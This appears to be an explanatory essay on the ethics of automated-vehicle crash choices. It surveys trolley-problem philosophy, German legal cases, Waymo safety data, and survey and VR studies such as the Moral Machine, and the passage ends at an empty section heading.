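# Public preferences and moral rules in the ethics of automated driving

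## Crash choices and the two kinds of moral reasoning

An automated vehicle is one whose software does all the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions. The ethics of automated driving covers liability, privacy and many other issues, but its best-known problem is the unavoidable crash. In a crash dilemma, every available manoeuvre will probably harm someone, so the vehicle's choice determines who is at risk. Survey respondents mostly want the vehicle to harm as few people as possible. Ethics codes and laws are more cautious. Several forbid weighing people by age, sex or health, and some discourage justifying one person's death by the survival of many.

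Suppose an automated vehicle carrying one passenger rounds a bend and three pedestrians are in its lane, too close for it to stop. It can brake in its lane and hit the three, swerve onto the pavement and hit one woman walking home, or swerve into a concrete barrier on the other side, which spares everyone on foot but endangers the passenger. This example leaves open why the three are in the road, though the reason matters a great deal in some moral views.

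### Outcomes and duties

A utilitarian judges an option by its total consequences, which here means deaths and injuries. If everyone on foot whom the vehicle hits will die, staying in the lane will kill three people and swerving onto the pavement will kill one. Hitting the barrier would probably cause fewer than one death on average, since the passenger has a seat belt and an airbag. The barrier is therefore the best option and the lane the worst. If there were no barrier, the best option would be to hit the woman. A vehicle that always took the manoeuvre with the lowest total expected harm would be following a policy of harm minimisation, which people who are not utilitarians can also favour.

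A deontological rule is a duty or prohibition that binds even when breaking it would produce a better total outcome. Many such rules distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) pointed out that most of us allow people in distant countries to starve. She thought there was surely something wrong with us for this, but that nobody considers it the same as sending them poisoned food. She called the duty to refrain from injuring people a negative duty and the duty to help them a positive one, and held that the negative duty is in general stricter. At first sight, this protects the woman on the pavement, an uninvolved person who did not help create the danger and is safe unless the vehicle turns towards her. Swerving would injure her to help three others.

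A different rule forbids using a person as a means. Kant's version is that one must treat humanity "always as an end and never as a means only". It is hard to say exactly what counts as using someone, but Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, considered a test of whether the rescue would still work if the victim vanished just before the agent acted. The swerve would save the three just as well if the woman vanished from the pavement, so by this test the vehicle does not use her. It would be using a cyclist if it steered into him because the impact would slow it down before it reached the three. Anyone who objects to the pavement swerve therefore needs a rule other than the ban on using people, most likely the rule against doing harm.

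### The tram and the trolley

It is less clear than it looks whether that rule forbids the swerve, and the best-known thought experiment in the field shows why. Foot devised it while writing about abortion. Catholic moralists defended some of their verdicts on abortion with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that one may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though one may not aim at it. To find out whether morality needs this doctrine, Foot compared two cases. In one, rioters hold five hostages, and a judge can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the other, the driver of a runaway tram can steer only from one narrow track to another, with five men at work on the first and one man on the second. Both cases exchange one life for five, but most people are appalled at the idea of framing the innocent man, while hardly anyone hesitates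 to say that the driver should steer toward the one.

Double effect explains this, because the judge needs the man's death for his plan and the driver does not. If the man on the track managed to cling to the tunnel wall, the driver would not "leap off and brain him with a crowbar". But Foot preferred another explanation. The judge would break a negative duty to perform a positive one, while the driver breaks a negative duty whichever way he steers, because his tram kills in either case. He should therefore do the least injury he can.

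This undermines the first reading of the pavement case. If the vehicle, or the company behind it, is in the tram driver's position, then hitting the three pedestrians is killing them rather than failing to help them. Someone who believes in strict negative duties then has a reason to steer towards the smaller group.

Thomson, who named the trolley problem, changed the case so that the driver has fainted and a passer-by stands next to a switch. If the passer-by does nothing, he kills nobody but lets five people die. On Foot's account he ought to leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought it plain that he may throw it. She contrasted him with a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up one healthy visitor for his organs, and with someone who could stop the trolley by pushing a fat man off a footbridge into its path. Everybody she asked said that these two may not go ahead, though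 they too would be killing one person to save five.

In 1985 Thomson explained the difference with two conditions. First, the passer-by redirects an existing threat from five people to one, whereas the surgeon does not, because organ failure does not threaten his visitor. Second, the passer-by's means do not in themselves wrong anyone. Turning a trolley onto a side track would not wrong the man there if it somehow missed him, whereas shoving a man off a bridge wrongs him even if he lands unhurt. Thomson did not think that the idea of using people could explain the difference. In one of her variants, the side track loops back, so the trolley would reach the five from behind if the one man's body did not stop it. The passer-by now needs him there, but she thought it was still permissible to throw the switch. Applied to the vehicle, her two conditions seem to allow the pavement swerve, because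 the same car would threaten fewer people and turning a steering wheel does not in itself wrong anyone.

Some deontologists do count lives. Foot thought that the driver must take the track with one man on it. Thomson thought in 1985 that the passer-by may turn the trolley but need not, and that he wrongs the man on the track if he does, since the man never offered his life and "the bystander volunteered it for him". She guessed that John Taurek, who had argued in 1977 against letting numbers decide whom to save, would toss a coin. *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, a critical article on her work, reports that she later came to think she had been wrong to reject Foot's solution. In her later paper, *Turning the Trolley*, the passer-by can also turn the trolley onto himself. Morality does not require that of him, and Thomson argued that he may not impose on another man a sacrifice he would not make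 himself. Choosing the barrier resembles this option, except that the software makes the choice and the passenger bears the risk. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* rejects her later view, so the matter is open even among people who accept strict duties.

Foot and Thomson took the verdicts about trolley cases as given and looked for the principle behind them, rather than trying to find out what the tram driver should do. For this reason, Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, treats the trolley problem as a paradox. Anyone who derives a rule for vehicles directly from the tram case is mistaking what Foot and Thomson assumed for something they concluded.

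### Two older cases from German law

German criminal lawyers had used similar cases earlier to ask about criminal guilt. In 1915 Josef Kohler imagined a motor car that can no longer stop in time but can still turn. There are people straight ahead, to the left and to the right, so someone will die wherever it goes, and the driver turns and kills one of them. Kohler said the law certainly could not punish him for that death, when others would have died if he had kept going straight. In 1951 Hans Welzel described a freight wagon that breaks loose on a steep mountain line and races towards a station where a passenger train is standing. At the last minute a railway official switches the points and sends the wagon into a siding, where it kills three workmen, as he knew it would. Welzel argued that the official is not culpable.

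Kohler's answer does not settle the modern case, despite the close resemblance, because he and Welzel were asking whether a court should punish one frightened person after the fact. German law separates whether an act was unlawful from whether the person who did it deserves blame, so one can excuse the railway official and still hold that he acted unlawfully. Excusing him does not justify a manufacturer in building the same response into every car it sells. This matters in Germany, where most legal scholars read the constitution's guarantee of human dignity as a ban on offsetting lives, that is, on treating the death of some people as justified by the survival of others.

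### A policy in place of a reflex

A human driver with half a second left brakes or swerves without applying a moral theory, and the outcome is partly luck. The people who write a vehicle's software have months to decide what it should do and colleagues to argue with. They write a general policy that will run in many vehicles, on streets they have never seen, and nobody knows at that point whom it will hurt.

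Ordinary morality treats policies of this kind differently from acts against a known person. Foot began her paper by observing that we think it all right to raise a country's level of education even if statistics predict that more people will kill themselves as a result, but not to kill a few people for the sake of cancer research. A crash policy resembles both cases, because its victims are statistical when an engineer writes it but one is a particular pedestrian when a vehicle carries it out. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about which of these moments should count.

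Software also blurs the line between doing and allowing. Thomson noticed that the trolley driver would kill the five by "just sitting there, doing nothing". A vehicle's motion planner is software that compares possible paths and selects one several times a second, so staying in the lane is as much a selection as swerving. Fiona Woollard argues in *The New Trolley Problem* that differences between human drivers and driverless cars affect both how the distinction between doing and allowing applies and how much it matters, but she does not reject the distinction. *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, a plainer summary of the argument, raises the possibility that minimising harm is not all that matters morally.

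In the tram case, it is also certain that anyone on the chosen track will die, though Foot admitted that real life would hardly ever be so certain. A vehicle may well be able to count the people in each direction, but it is much less able to predict whether a given person will jump clear or survive the impact. It can instead compare risks, meaning the probability that a person is hit multiplied by the severity of the harm. Applying a rule about killing to such risks requires further argument.

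### Whether such cases are too rare to matter

A common complaint is that crash dilemmas are a distraction. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* likens the arrival of the trolley problem in this debate to a "death knell of any serious conversation", because it draws attention away from how the vehicles work and from the ethical questions they really raise. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) warns that talk of cars that select victims could delay vehicles that are reliably safer than human drivers, because people overrate vivid dangers and neglect the statistics of ordinary crashes. Engineers tend to say that the right answer to a crash dilemma is to avoid it by driving slowly enough and keeping enough distance.

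The safety record supports this complaint. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of an expected 58. Seven of its crashes injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93. It has not yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths alone. These are the company's own figures, but *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, also found a large reduction. It puts Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police 68% below that of human drivers, over about 50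 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024.

Waymo's categories do not record whether the software ever had to choose between victims. But its cars had only three serious crashes in 271 million miles, so at most about three such dilemmas can have ended in a serious injury, and quite possibly none did. The fleet is small, however, compared with all the driving in the United States. Americans drove some 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, and at Waymo's rate that distance would produce around 35,000 serious crashes a year. This estimate could be several times too high or too low, because it rests on three crashes on city streets. But if only one in a thousand of the 35,000 crashes involved a real choice, there would be 35 such cases a year in the United States, and the software would do something in each of them whether or not anybody had considered beforehand what it should do.

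The better reply relies on ordinary driving rather than crash dilemmas. When an automated vehicle overtakes a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the opposite lane, moving out gives the cyclist more room but brings the passenger closer to the lorry, while keeping in puts more of the risk on the cyclist. Nearly all such passes end without injury, but over millions of them the width of the gap helps to determine how many cyclists and how many passengers are hurt, and somebody has to set that width. Braking hard for someone at the kerb raises a similar question, because it can endanger the people in the car behind. A utilitarian would choose the gap that minimises total expected injuries. A deontologist may first ask whether the passenger, who chose the ride and benefits from it, is entitled to shift any of its danger onto the cyclist.

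## What people choose when asked who should be spared

Researchers have mostly studied public preferences through crash dilemmas rather than everyday choices, such as how much room to give a cyclist, because a choice between two definite outcomes is easy to score. The answers still depend on what participants see and how researchers score their choices. At Osnabrück University in Germany, participants steered a virtual car themselves, while visitors to the Moral Machine website chose what an automated vehicle should do.

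### Steering a virtual car

In the Osnabrück experiments, participants wore a headset that showed a two-lane road from the driver's seat. Fog hid the road ahead until the car was close to two obstacles, one in each lane. Participants could not brake, but they could change lanes with the arrow keys until the car was about 15 metres from the obstacles. The controls then stopped working, so that nobody could steer between them, and the screen went dark around the moment of impact.

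In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) tested whether a simple formula could predict such choices. Their 105 participants, mostly students and visitors to a philosophy conference, faced pairs drawn from 17 obstacles (objects, animals, people and groups) and an empty lane. The researchers gave each obstacle a single "value of life" score, and the formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a participant would spare one obstacle over the other. A boy scored 2.76 and a man 2.12. Leaving aside small adjustments for the lanes, the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.64), or about 65%, that a participant would spare the boy.

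When participants had four seconds to decide, the formula correctly predicted 91.6% of their choices. The figure is this high partly because many of the pairs set a person against an animal or an object, and because the researchers had removed three participants whose choices mostly contradicted the model. A simpler formula with only five scores, for empty lanes, objects, animals, people and groups, correctly predicted 91.2%. Giving a boy and a man different scores therefore barely improved the predictions, though the experiment included few direct choices between people.

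In some trials, participants had only one second to decide. When one lane was empty, they hit the obstacle in the other lane 12.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% when they had four seconds. Sütfeld and colleagues treat these collisions as mistakes, since hardly anyone would choose them on purpose. They also note that drivers usually get less than a second in a real emergency. Choices made in four seconds are therefore a poor guide to how people would drive, and better evidence of what they would want if they had time to think.

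Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, directly tested how group size affects whom people spare. They analysed the choices of 189 people, two thirds of them men, with an average age of 24. The car drove at a constant 36 km/h, and participants had four seconds to decide. In three of the trials, one man stood in one lane and two, four or six men stood in the other. Seven participants hit the group of two, twelve the group of four and seven the group of six. Across the three trials, participants spared the larger group 95.4% of the time. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, analysed the same 189 people, so their paper is a second account of this experiment rather than a replication.

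This is a utilitarian-like preference, but it is little evidence of anyone's reasons. The participants were in the position of Foot's tram driver, who should steer towards the smaller group even on her strict view of negative duties. Bergmann and colleagues accept that the result fits deontological as well as utilitarian views. The trials with a pavement or a cliff are more informative, because in them the two kinds of reasoning can lead to different choices.

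### The pavement, the cliff and the child

In the pavement trials, one man stood on the pavement and two to seven stood in the road. The car always started in the road, so participants had to mount the kerb to spare the group. With two men in the road, 85% of participants did so, and with three or more, about 92% did. Only 2.6% of participants never drove onto the pavement. Most participants also drove onto the pavement and hit an adult to spare a child in the road.

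Faulhaber and colleagues call the effect of the pavement surprisingly small. That is fair for the larger groups, but with two men in the road, 15% of participants hit the larger group, about four times the share that did so when both lanes were ordinary road. Some of this difference may reflect reluctance to change lanes, since the car's starting lane was random only with ordinary lanes. Sütfeld and colleagues had found a slight reluctance of this kind when people had four seconds to decide. Even so, a large majority did what a rule protecting uninvolved people would forbid. Nothing in the scenario indicated why the men were in the road, so participants had no particular reason to blame them.

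In another set of trials, participants could save a group only by driving off a cliff. They did so 52% of the time for two people, 57% for three, 63% for four and roughly 70% for five, six or seven. Bergmann and colleagues found that, across all six trials, 39% of participants always sacrificed themselves and 20% never did. Another 17% switched to sacrificing themselves once the group was large enough, and 24% followed no consistent pattern.

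Nobody in a headset fears for their life, so far fewer people may be willing to die in a real crash. But some participants said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anyone. One of them therefore drove into the group, expecting only to injure people, because he thought going off the cliff would kill him. The researchers counted him as saving himself, although he was arguably minimising harm. The percentages could therefore be too high or too low.

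Age had a large effect. About 90% of participants spared a child rather than a man or an old man, and 72% spared the man rather than the old man. To check that participants were not just reacting to size, the researchers added a kneeling man as tall as the child. Participants spared the child rather than the kneeling man 79% of the time, but they also spared the kneeling man rather than a standing man of the same age 62% of the time. Bergmann and colleagues suggest that participants thought the kneeling man was more likely to be badly hurt because his head was lower. If so, they considered the severity of harm as well as the number of people, and part of the preference for children may come from a belief that children are more fragile.

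*How does the method change what we measure?* compared virtual reality with written dilemmas in two studies and found only minor differences in what people chose, so the headset does not seem to produce these results.

### How the Moral Machine builds a dilemma

The Osnabrück participants were few, young and mostly from one German city. By contrast, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected 39.61 million decisions from website visitors in 233 countries and territories. They launched the site in June 2016 and translated it into nine more languages.

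Each screen shows two pictures of an automated vehicle whose brakes have failed. In one it stays on course, and in the other it swerves. Either way it kills between one and five characters from a set of 20, which includes a baby in a pushchair, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The visitor answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two pictures, and has no third option.

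A session consists of 13 dilemmas. Two compare humans with pets, two compare a larger group with a smaller one, and eight compare characters by age, sex, physical fitness or social status, with two dilemmas for each. The remaining one is completely random. In every dilemma, the software also randomises which group the vehicle will hit if it stays on course, whether one group is inside the vehicle, and whether the pedestrians are crossing on a green signal, on a red one or with no signal. The six comparisons and these three features make nine factors and about 26 million possible dilemmas.

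The supplement to the paper explains what each comparison contains. In a number dilemma, both sides have the same characters, but one side has one to four extra. The extras can be any of the 20 characters, including cats, so the larger group may not contain more people. For social status, Awad and colleagues analysed only dilemmas that compare homeless people with executives, and left out those with criminals, doctors or pregnant women. For lawfulness, they used only dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians, one crossing on green and the other on red.

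### From clicks to an effect size

The number reported for each factor is the average marginal component effect. It is the change in the probability that people spare a group when one feature of the group changes, averaged over everything else in the dilemma. Suppose that visitors judge 2,000 dilemmas between young and elderly characters. The vehicle spares the young by staying on course in half of them and by swerving in the other half. The counts below are invented.

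| | Visitors spare the young | Visitors spare the elderly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying spares the young | 775 | 225 | 1,000 |
| Swerving spares the young | 715 | 285 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,490 | 510 | 2,000 |

Visitors spare the young in 1,490 of 2,000 cases (74.5%) and the elderly in 25.5%, so the effect of age is 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49. In the same table, they stay on course in 775 + 285 = 1,060 cases (53%) and swerve in 47%, so the effect of staying on course is 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06. One set of answers can measure both effects because the software varies age and direction independently. If swerving had always spared the young, we couldn't distinguish a preference for the young from a preference for swerving.

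These two effects, 0.49 and 0.06, are Awad and colleagues' worldwide results. Adding one to an effect and dividing by two gives the share of choices, so an effect of 0.49 means that about three in four choices favoured the young.

The size of an effect does not show how many people hold a preference. An effect of 0.49 would result if everyone favoured the young about three times in four, or if 49% of people always spared the young and the other 51% ignored age. The size also depends on the study's design. In the main data, an age dilemma always compares younger characters with older ones. The researchers later added some dilemmas in which both groups are of the same type, so age cannot influence the choice. They calculated that giving these equal weight would halve the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species but leave the effect of number unchanged. It is therefore risky to conclude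 from similar effects of age and number that people care equally about both.

### Which results harm minimisation predicts

Worldwide, respondents' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Awad and colleagues show most of the worldwide effects only as bars in a chart, but they also plot them for 130 countries. The ranges below are approximate readings of the country plots.

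| Preference | Effect across countries | Share of choices | Does counting human deaths predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65% to 85% | Yes |
| More characters over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% | Yes |
| Young over elderly | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% | No, unless years of life count |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63% to 73% | No |
| Higher over lower status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60% to 75% | No |
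| Staying over swerving | 0 to 0.09 | 50% to 55% | No |

Harm minimisation predicts the preference for larger groups, but that preference looks much weaker on the Moral Machine than in Osnabrück, where people spared the larger group in 95.4% of choices, which would correspond to an effect of about 0.91. At least some of the difference comes from the studies' designs. The Osnabrück groups contained only similar-looking men, whereas on the Moral Machine the extra character might be a cat, and the larger group might be crossing on red. Some visitors probably also misread the pictures. Awad and colleagues found stronger effects among people who opened the written description of a dilemma, and suggest that their figures may therefore be too low.

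Age is harder to classify. Harm minimisation favours sparing a boy over an elderly man if harm is measured in years of life lost, but not if it is measured in deaths. The idea that children are more fragile cannot explain the preference here, because every character the vehicle hits is certain to die. There is independent evidence that people count years. Sütfeld and colleagues cite a large survey on road-safety spending, by Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, in which the number of life-years saved mattered more to respondents than the number of lives.

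The preference for higher social status can't be reinterpreted in this way. The groups in these dilemmas are the same size and everyone in the losing group dies, yet visitors in every country favoured executives over homeless people. A possible utilitarian defence, that executives do more for others, would be stronger for doctors, whom the researchers left out of this comparison. The country data also suggest that status and number are separate concerns. Countries with a stronger preference for larger groups also tended to have a stronger preference for the young (a correlation of 0.65), but the correlation between the preferences for larger groups and for higher status was only 0.17.

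Sparing people who cross on green does not save more lives in the dilemma itself. One could defend this preference on utilitarian grounds, as a way of encouraging people to obey signals, but a simpler explanation is that visitors thought those who had created the danger should bear more of it, which is closer to a deontological concern about responsibility. Visitors also had a very slight preference for staying on course, which they chose 53% of the time. This fits the view that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The preference may be so small because visitors were judging what a vehicle should do, and regarded staying and swerving as equally its choice.

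The data show that people strongly prefer to save more lives, but also have several preferences about whom to save. Some of these conflict with harm minimisation when they are strong enough to outweigh an extra life, so the data do not show that the public are utilitarians.

### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped countries with similar profiles into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France and some places with French influence.

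Preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. The clusters hardly differed in the weight they gave to lawfulness, or to whether someone was a pedestrian or a passenger.

Some of the differences between countries correlate with measures of culture, wealth, law and inequality. Respondents in individualistic countries were more inclined to spare the larger group, while those in collectivist countries, where people place more emphasis on respect for elders, were less inclined to spare the young. Respondents in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare people crossing illegally. The preference for sparing executives over homeless people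 was stronger in countries with more unequal incomes. Awad and colleagues do not claim to know what causes these correlations.

The Moral Machine's country scores can exaggerate national differences, because its public map sets the weakest of 117 countries at 0 and the strongest at 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reproduces the scores for four countries. For sparing more people, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. The weakest national effect was about 0.4, so by a rough conversion even Japanese respondents chose the larger group about 70% of the time, compared with about 77% for Americans. For sparing the young, Mexico scores 0.68, the United States 0.63, Japan 0.28 and China 0.10, and even China's score corresponds to a clear majority of choices.

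The clusters have a similar problem. Before grouping the countries, the researchers rescaled each effect by how much it varied between countries, so slight differences between countries on whether to stay on course count as much as large ones on whether to spare pets. The groups match an established map of world cultures much better than random groups would, but the match is loose. When the researchers divided the countries into nine groups instead of three, Vietnam and Tunisia were in the same group as the United Kingdom and the United States.

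For a manufacturer, the more useful finding may be how rarely the direction of a preference differs between countries. In all 130 countries, respondents on average favoured sparing larger groups, the young, people obeying the law and those of higher status. The strength of each preference varied by country, which matters only when preferences conflict, for example when a vehicle must choose between two elderly people and one child.

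### Who answered

The visitors were not a representative sample of their countries' populations. Around 70% were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues reply that testing nine factors on representative samples in so many countries would have been practically impossible. They add that people who enjoy such a website resemble the likely early users of automated vehicles. This second argument is weak where pedestrians are concerned, since they bear the risk whether or not they like the technology.

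The researchers' statistical answers to concerns about their unrepresentative sample are better. Almost half a million visitors filled in a survey about themselves, and none of the six characteristics examined, including age, sex, income and religiosity, changed any result by as much as 10 percentage points. Men, for example, were 6 percentage points less likely than women to spare female characters, so replacing a sample that is 70% male with a balanced one would change the share of choices that spare women by only about one percentage point. When the researchers reweighted their American respondents to match census data on age, sex, income and education, only the small preference for pedestrians over passengers changed noticeably.

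Reweighting cannot correct for differences that the survey did not measure. Awad and colleagues, who reweighted only the United States data, acknowledge that the method assumes a 60-year-old woman who plays the Moral Machine thinks like other women of her age and background. They also note that the national differences agree with other evidence about culture, which is a good sign that people's answers were not random. But a sample of young men in each country could rank the countries correctly and still misstate how strong people's preferences are in all of them. Awad and colleagues advise policymakers not to treat the data as the final word.

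The answers are also getting old. Awad and colleagues published them in 2018 and warned that preferences might change once automated vehicles were on the roads and had killed identifiable people. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment at close to its original scale in 2025 or 2026. Instead, researchers have reused its materials and results. The 2025 paper *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* describes a laboratory experiment with the original pictures, in which participants chose an outcome and then saw what an AI had supposedly decided. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) and *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compare language models' choices with the human results published in 2018. None of these papers tests whether people would still give the same answers.

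### What visitors could not say

The dilemmas leave out most of the uncertainty of a real crash. They assume that the vehicle can identify with certainty who is a child and who is an executive, and that everyone it hits will die. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but say they needed them to keep the project manageable. In the Osnabrück trials, participants gave extra protection to a kneeling man, apparently because he was more likely to be seriously injured. Moral Machine visitors cannot express that concern because every collision is fatal.

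The forced choice is a bigger problem. Visitors had to kill one group or the other, so those who thought a vehicle should ignore status could not say so. Awad and colleagues reply that visitors could follow a simple rule, such as always letting the car go straight. A visitor who did that would, on average, contribute nothing to the measured effect of status. But the visitor would have to think of the rule unprompted and stick to it, and the results would show a preference for staying on course rather than an objection to ranking people.

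This makes the status result especially hard to interpret. An effect of 0.3, which is within the national range, could arise if 30% of people always spare the executive and 70% choose on other grounds, many of whom might be appalled by the comparison. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the forced choice produces the apparent preference for treating lives unequally.

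## Why people's answers change with the question

### Adding equal treatment as an answer

Bigman and Gray tested their objection by asking people directly how manufacturers should program self-driving cars. In their first study they analysed answers from 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, whose age, sex and ethnicity roughly matched those of each population. They asked eight questions, one for each factor in the Moral Machine except species. About half of the participants had to choose between two options, such as a car killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The rest could also answer that the car should treat the two groups equally. In the question about men and women, 87.7% of people given two options chose to save women, while 97.9% of those given the third option chose equal treatment.

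In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the Moral Machine's creators, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, argued that Bigman and Gray's wording made the third option, equal treatment, more attractive because only the first two options mentioned killing. They pointed out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy. Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a second study, of 843 Americans, where the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal characteristics. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, so the wording matters. But 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore sex, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% status. The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

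Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors to the Moral Machine could set a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning no preference, and 585,531 of them moved at least one. The most common setting for status was equality, although visitors' choices in the dilemmas had favoured executives over homeless people. Equality was also the most common setting for sex and fitness, but not for age, lawfulness, species or number. The result for age differs from that in Bigman and Gray's first sample, where about 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. One possible reason is that each slider started at a position estimated by the software from the visitor's earlier choices. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern among the visitors who had moved each slider, but even those visitors may have left it close to its starting position.

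Both methods find a preference for saving more people. In Bigman and Gray's first study, the question about number was the only one on which equal treatment was not the most common answer. Someone who saves five people rather than one can still say that they are giving every life the same weight. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans would rather allow a car on the road that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of people, than one that also considers age, sex and status. Most people therefore seem to think, on reflection, that a vehicle should consider how many people it could save but not who they are.

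### Approving of a car and buying it

People hold that view less firmly when they imagine owning the vehicle. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six surveys of Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a vehicle to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second survey, of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of people the vehicle could save.

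The third survey asked 259 people to imagine riding with somebody else, in some cases a member of their family. They still rated the sacrifice as more moral than not. But when they rated how likely they were to buy a vehicle that would sacrifice them and their relative, the median was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a vehicle that would protect them. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points between several algorithms. The algorithm that sacrificed its passenger to save ten pedestrians received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as software for other people's cars, and 33 as software for the participants' own cars.

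Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, where each person gains by acting in a way that leaves everyone worse off if everyone does it. Suppose a town has 100 crash dilemmas, each between one passenger and ten pedestrians, and everyone in the town both drives and walks. If all the cars protect their passengers, 1,000 pedestrians will die, compared with 100 passengers if all the cars minimise deaths, so everyone's risk is ten times lower when cars minimise deaths. But people are hardly ever on foot in front of their own car, so its software affects their safety mainly when they are inside it. Each person is therefore safer in a car that protects its passenger, whatever the neighbours buy, but if everyone buys one, 1,000 people will die.

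A law that binds everyone is the usual remedy, as with compulsory vaccination, but the participants did not want one. In the fifth survey, of 376 people, average support for legally requiring the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, though it was higher for algorithms than for human drivers. In the sixth, of 393 people, the median stated likelihood of buying a vehicle was 59 out of 100 without such regulation and 21 with it.

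Bonnefon and colleagues therefore argue that mandating self-sacrificing software could increase deaths overall. Automated vehicles should prevent many ordinary crashes, so if the mandate slowed their adoption, the extra deaths could outnumber the lives it saved in crash dilemmas. For example, if the software saved 100 people a year in a country where full adoption would save 20,000 a year, delaying full adoption by one year would cancel out 200 years of the mandate's benefits.

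These numbers are invented, but the argument assumes only that crash dilemmas are rare and that a mandate would put buyers off. These two assumptions are in some tension, because if the dilemmas are rare, a mandate adds almost nothing to a buyer's own danger. Buyers would then stay away only because they had overestimated that danger, and better information might bring them back. The survey answers also date from 2015, when hardly anyone had ridden in such a vehicle, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that people's answers may change. The answers are even weaker evidence about robotaxis, because their passengers pay for a ride and don't choose the software.

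### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, a commentary on these surveys, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017) object that participants saw only the passenger's side, although car buyers are also pedestrians. They predict that people who imagined both roles would answer more consistently, but they report no data. The prediction is doubtful for purchases, because remembering that they are also pedestrians gives buyers a reason to want other people's cars to minimise deaths, but does not make their own car safer. It is more plausible for a mandate, which would cover everybody's car.

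In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) report four online experiments in which they randomly assigned 1,390 Germans to imagine being a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Participants saw sketches of a vehicle that had to kill either the people inside it or the people in the road, and had 15 seconds to choose. Two experiments set one passenger against one, two, five or ten pedestrians, and the other two set one pedestrian against the same numbers of passengers. The researchers ran each version once with a young sample that included many students and once with an older group from a research panel.

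In all four experiments, people in the pedestrian's role were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and people in the passenger's role were the least willing. But the number of people at risk affected answers in every role. In the panel sample, most people in the passenger's role would die to save two or more pedestrians, and most of those in the pedestrian's role would die to save a larger group of passengers. In three of the experiments, once the larger group was big enough, observers' answers became statistically indistinguishable from those of people in that group's role. An observer's view therefore tends to match the interests of whichever side has more people, rather than being a fixed compromise between the two.

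People may claim to be more selfless than they are, so Mayer and colleagues ran a fifth experiment in which most participants could answer without revealing their own view. All 1,380 participants imagined being a lone pedestrian in front of a vehicle with five passengers. A third of them said directly whether they agreed that the vehicle should sacrifice the passengers to save the pedestrian. The others saw that statement next to one about their month of birth, such as "I was born in November or December", and reported only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two statements, or with both or neither.

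About 15.8% of Germans are born in those two months, and knowing this share makes it possible to estimate the group's answer. If 40% want the vehicle to save them, the share who choose "both or neither" should be 0.40 × 0.158 + 0.60 × 0.842, or about 57%. The researchers did this calculation in reverse and estimated that 40.1% wanted the vehicle to save them, compared with 41.0% of those who had answered directly. The same technique had lowered the estimated share of people who washed their hands properly during the pandemic from 94.5% to 78.1%, so it can detect answers people give to look good. It doesn't show whether people correctly predict what they would want with a real car coming towards them.

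### Time to think, red lights and the front seat

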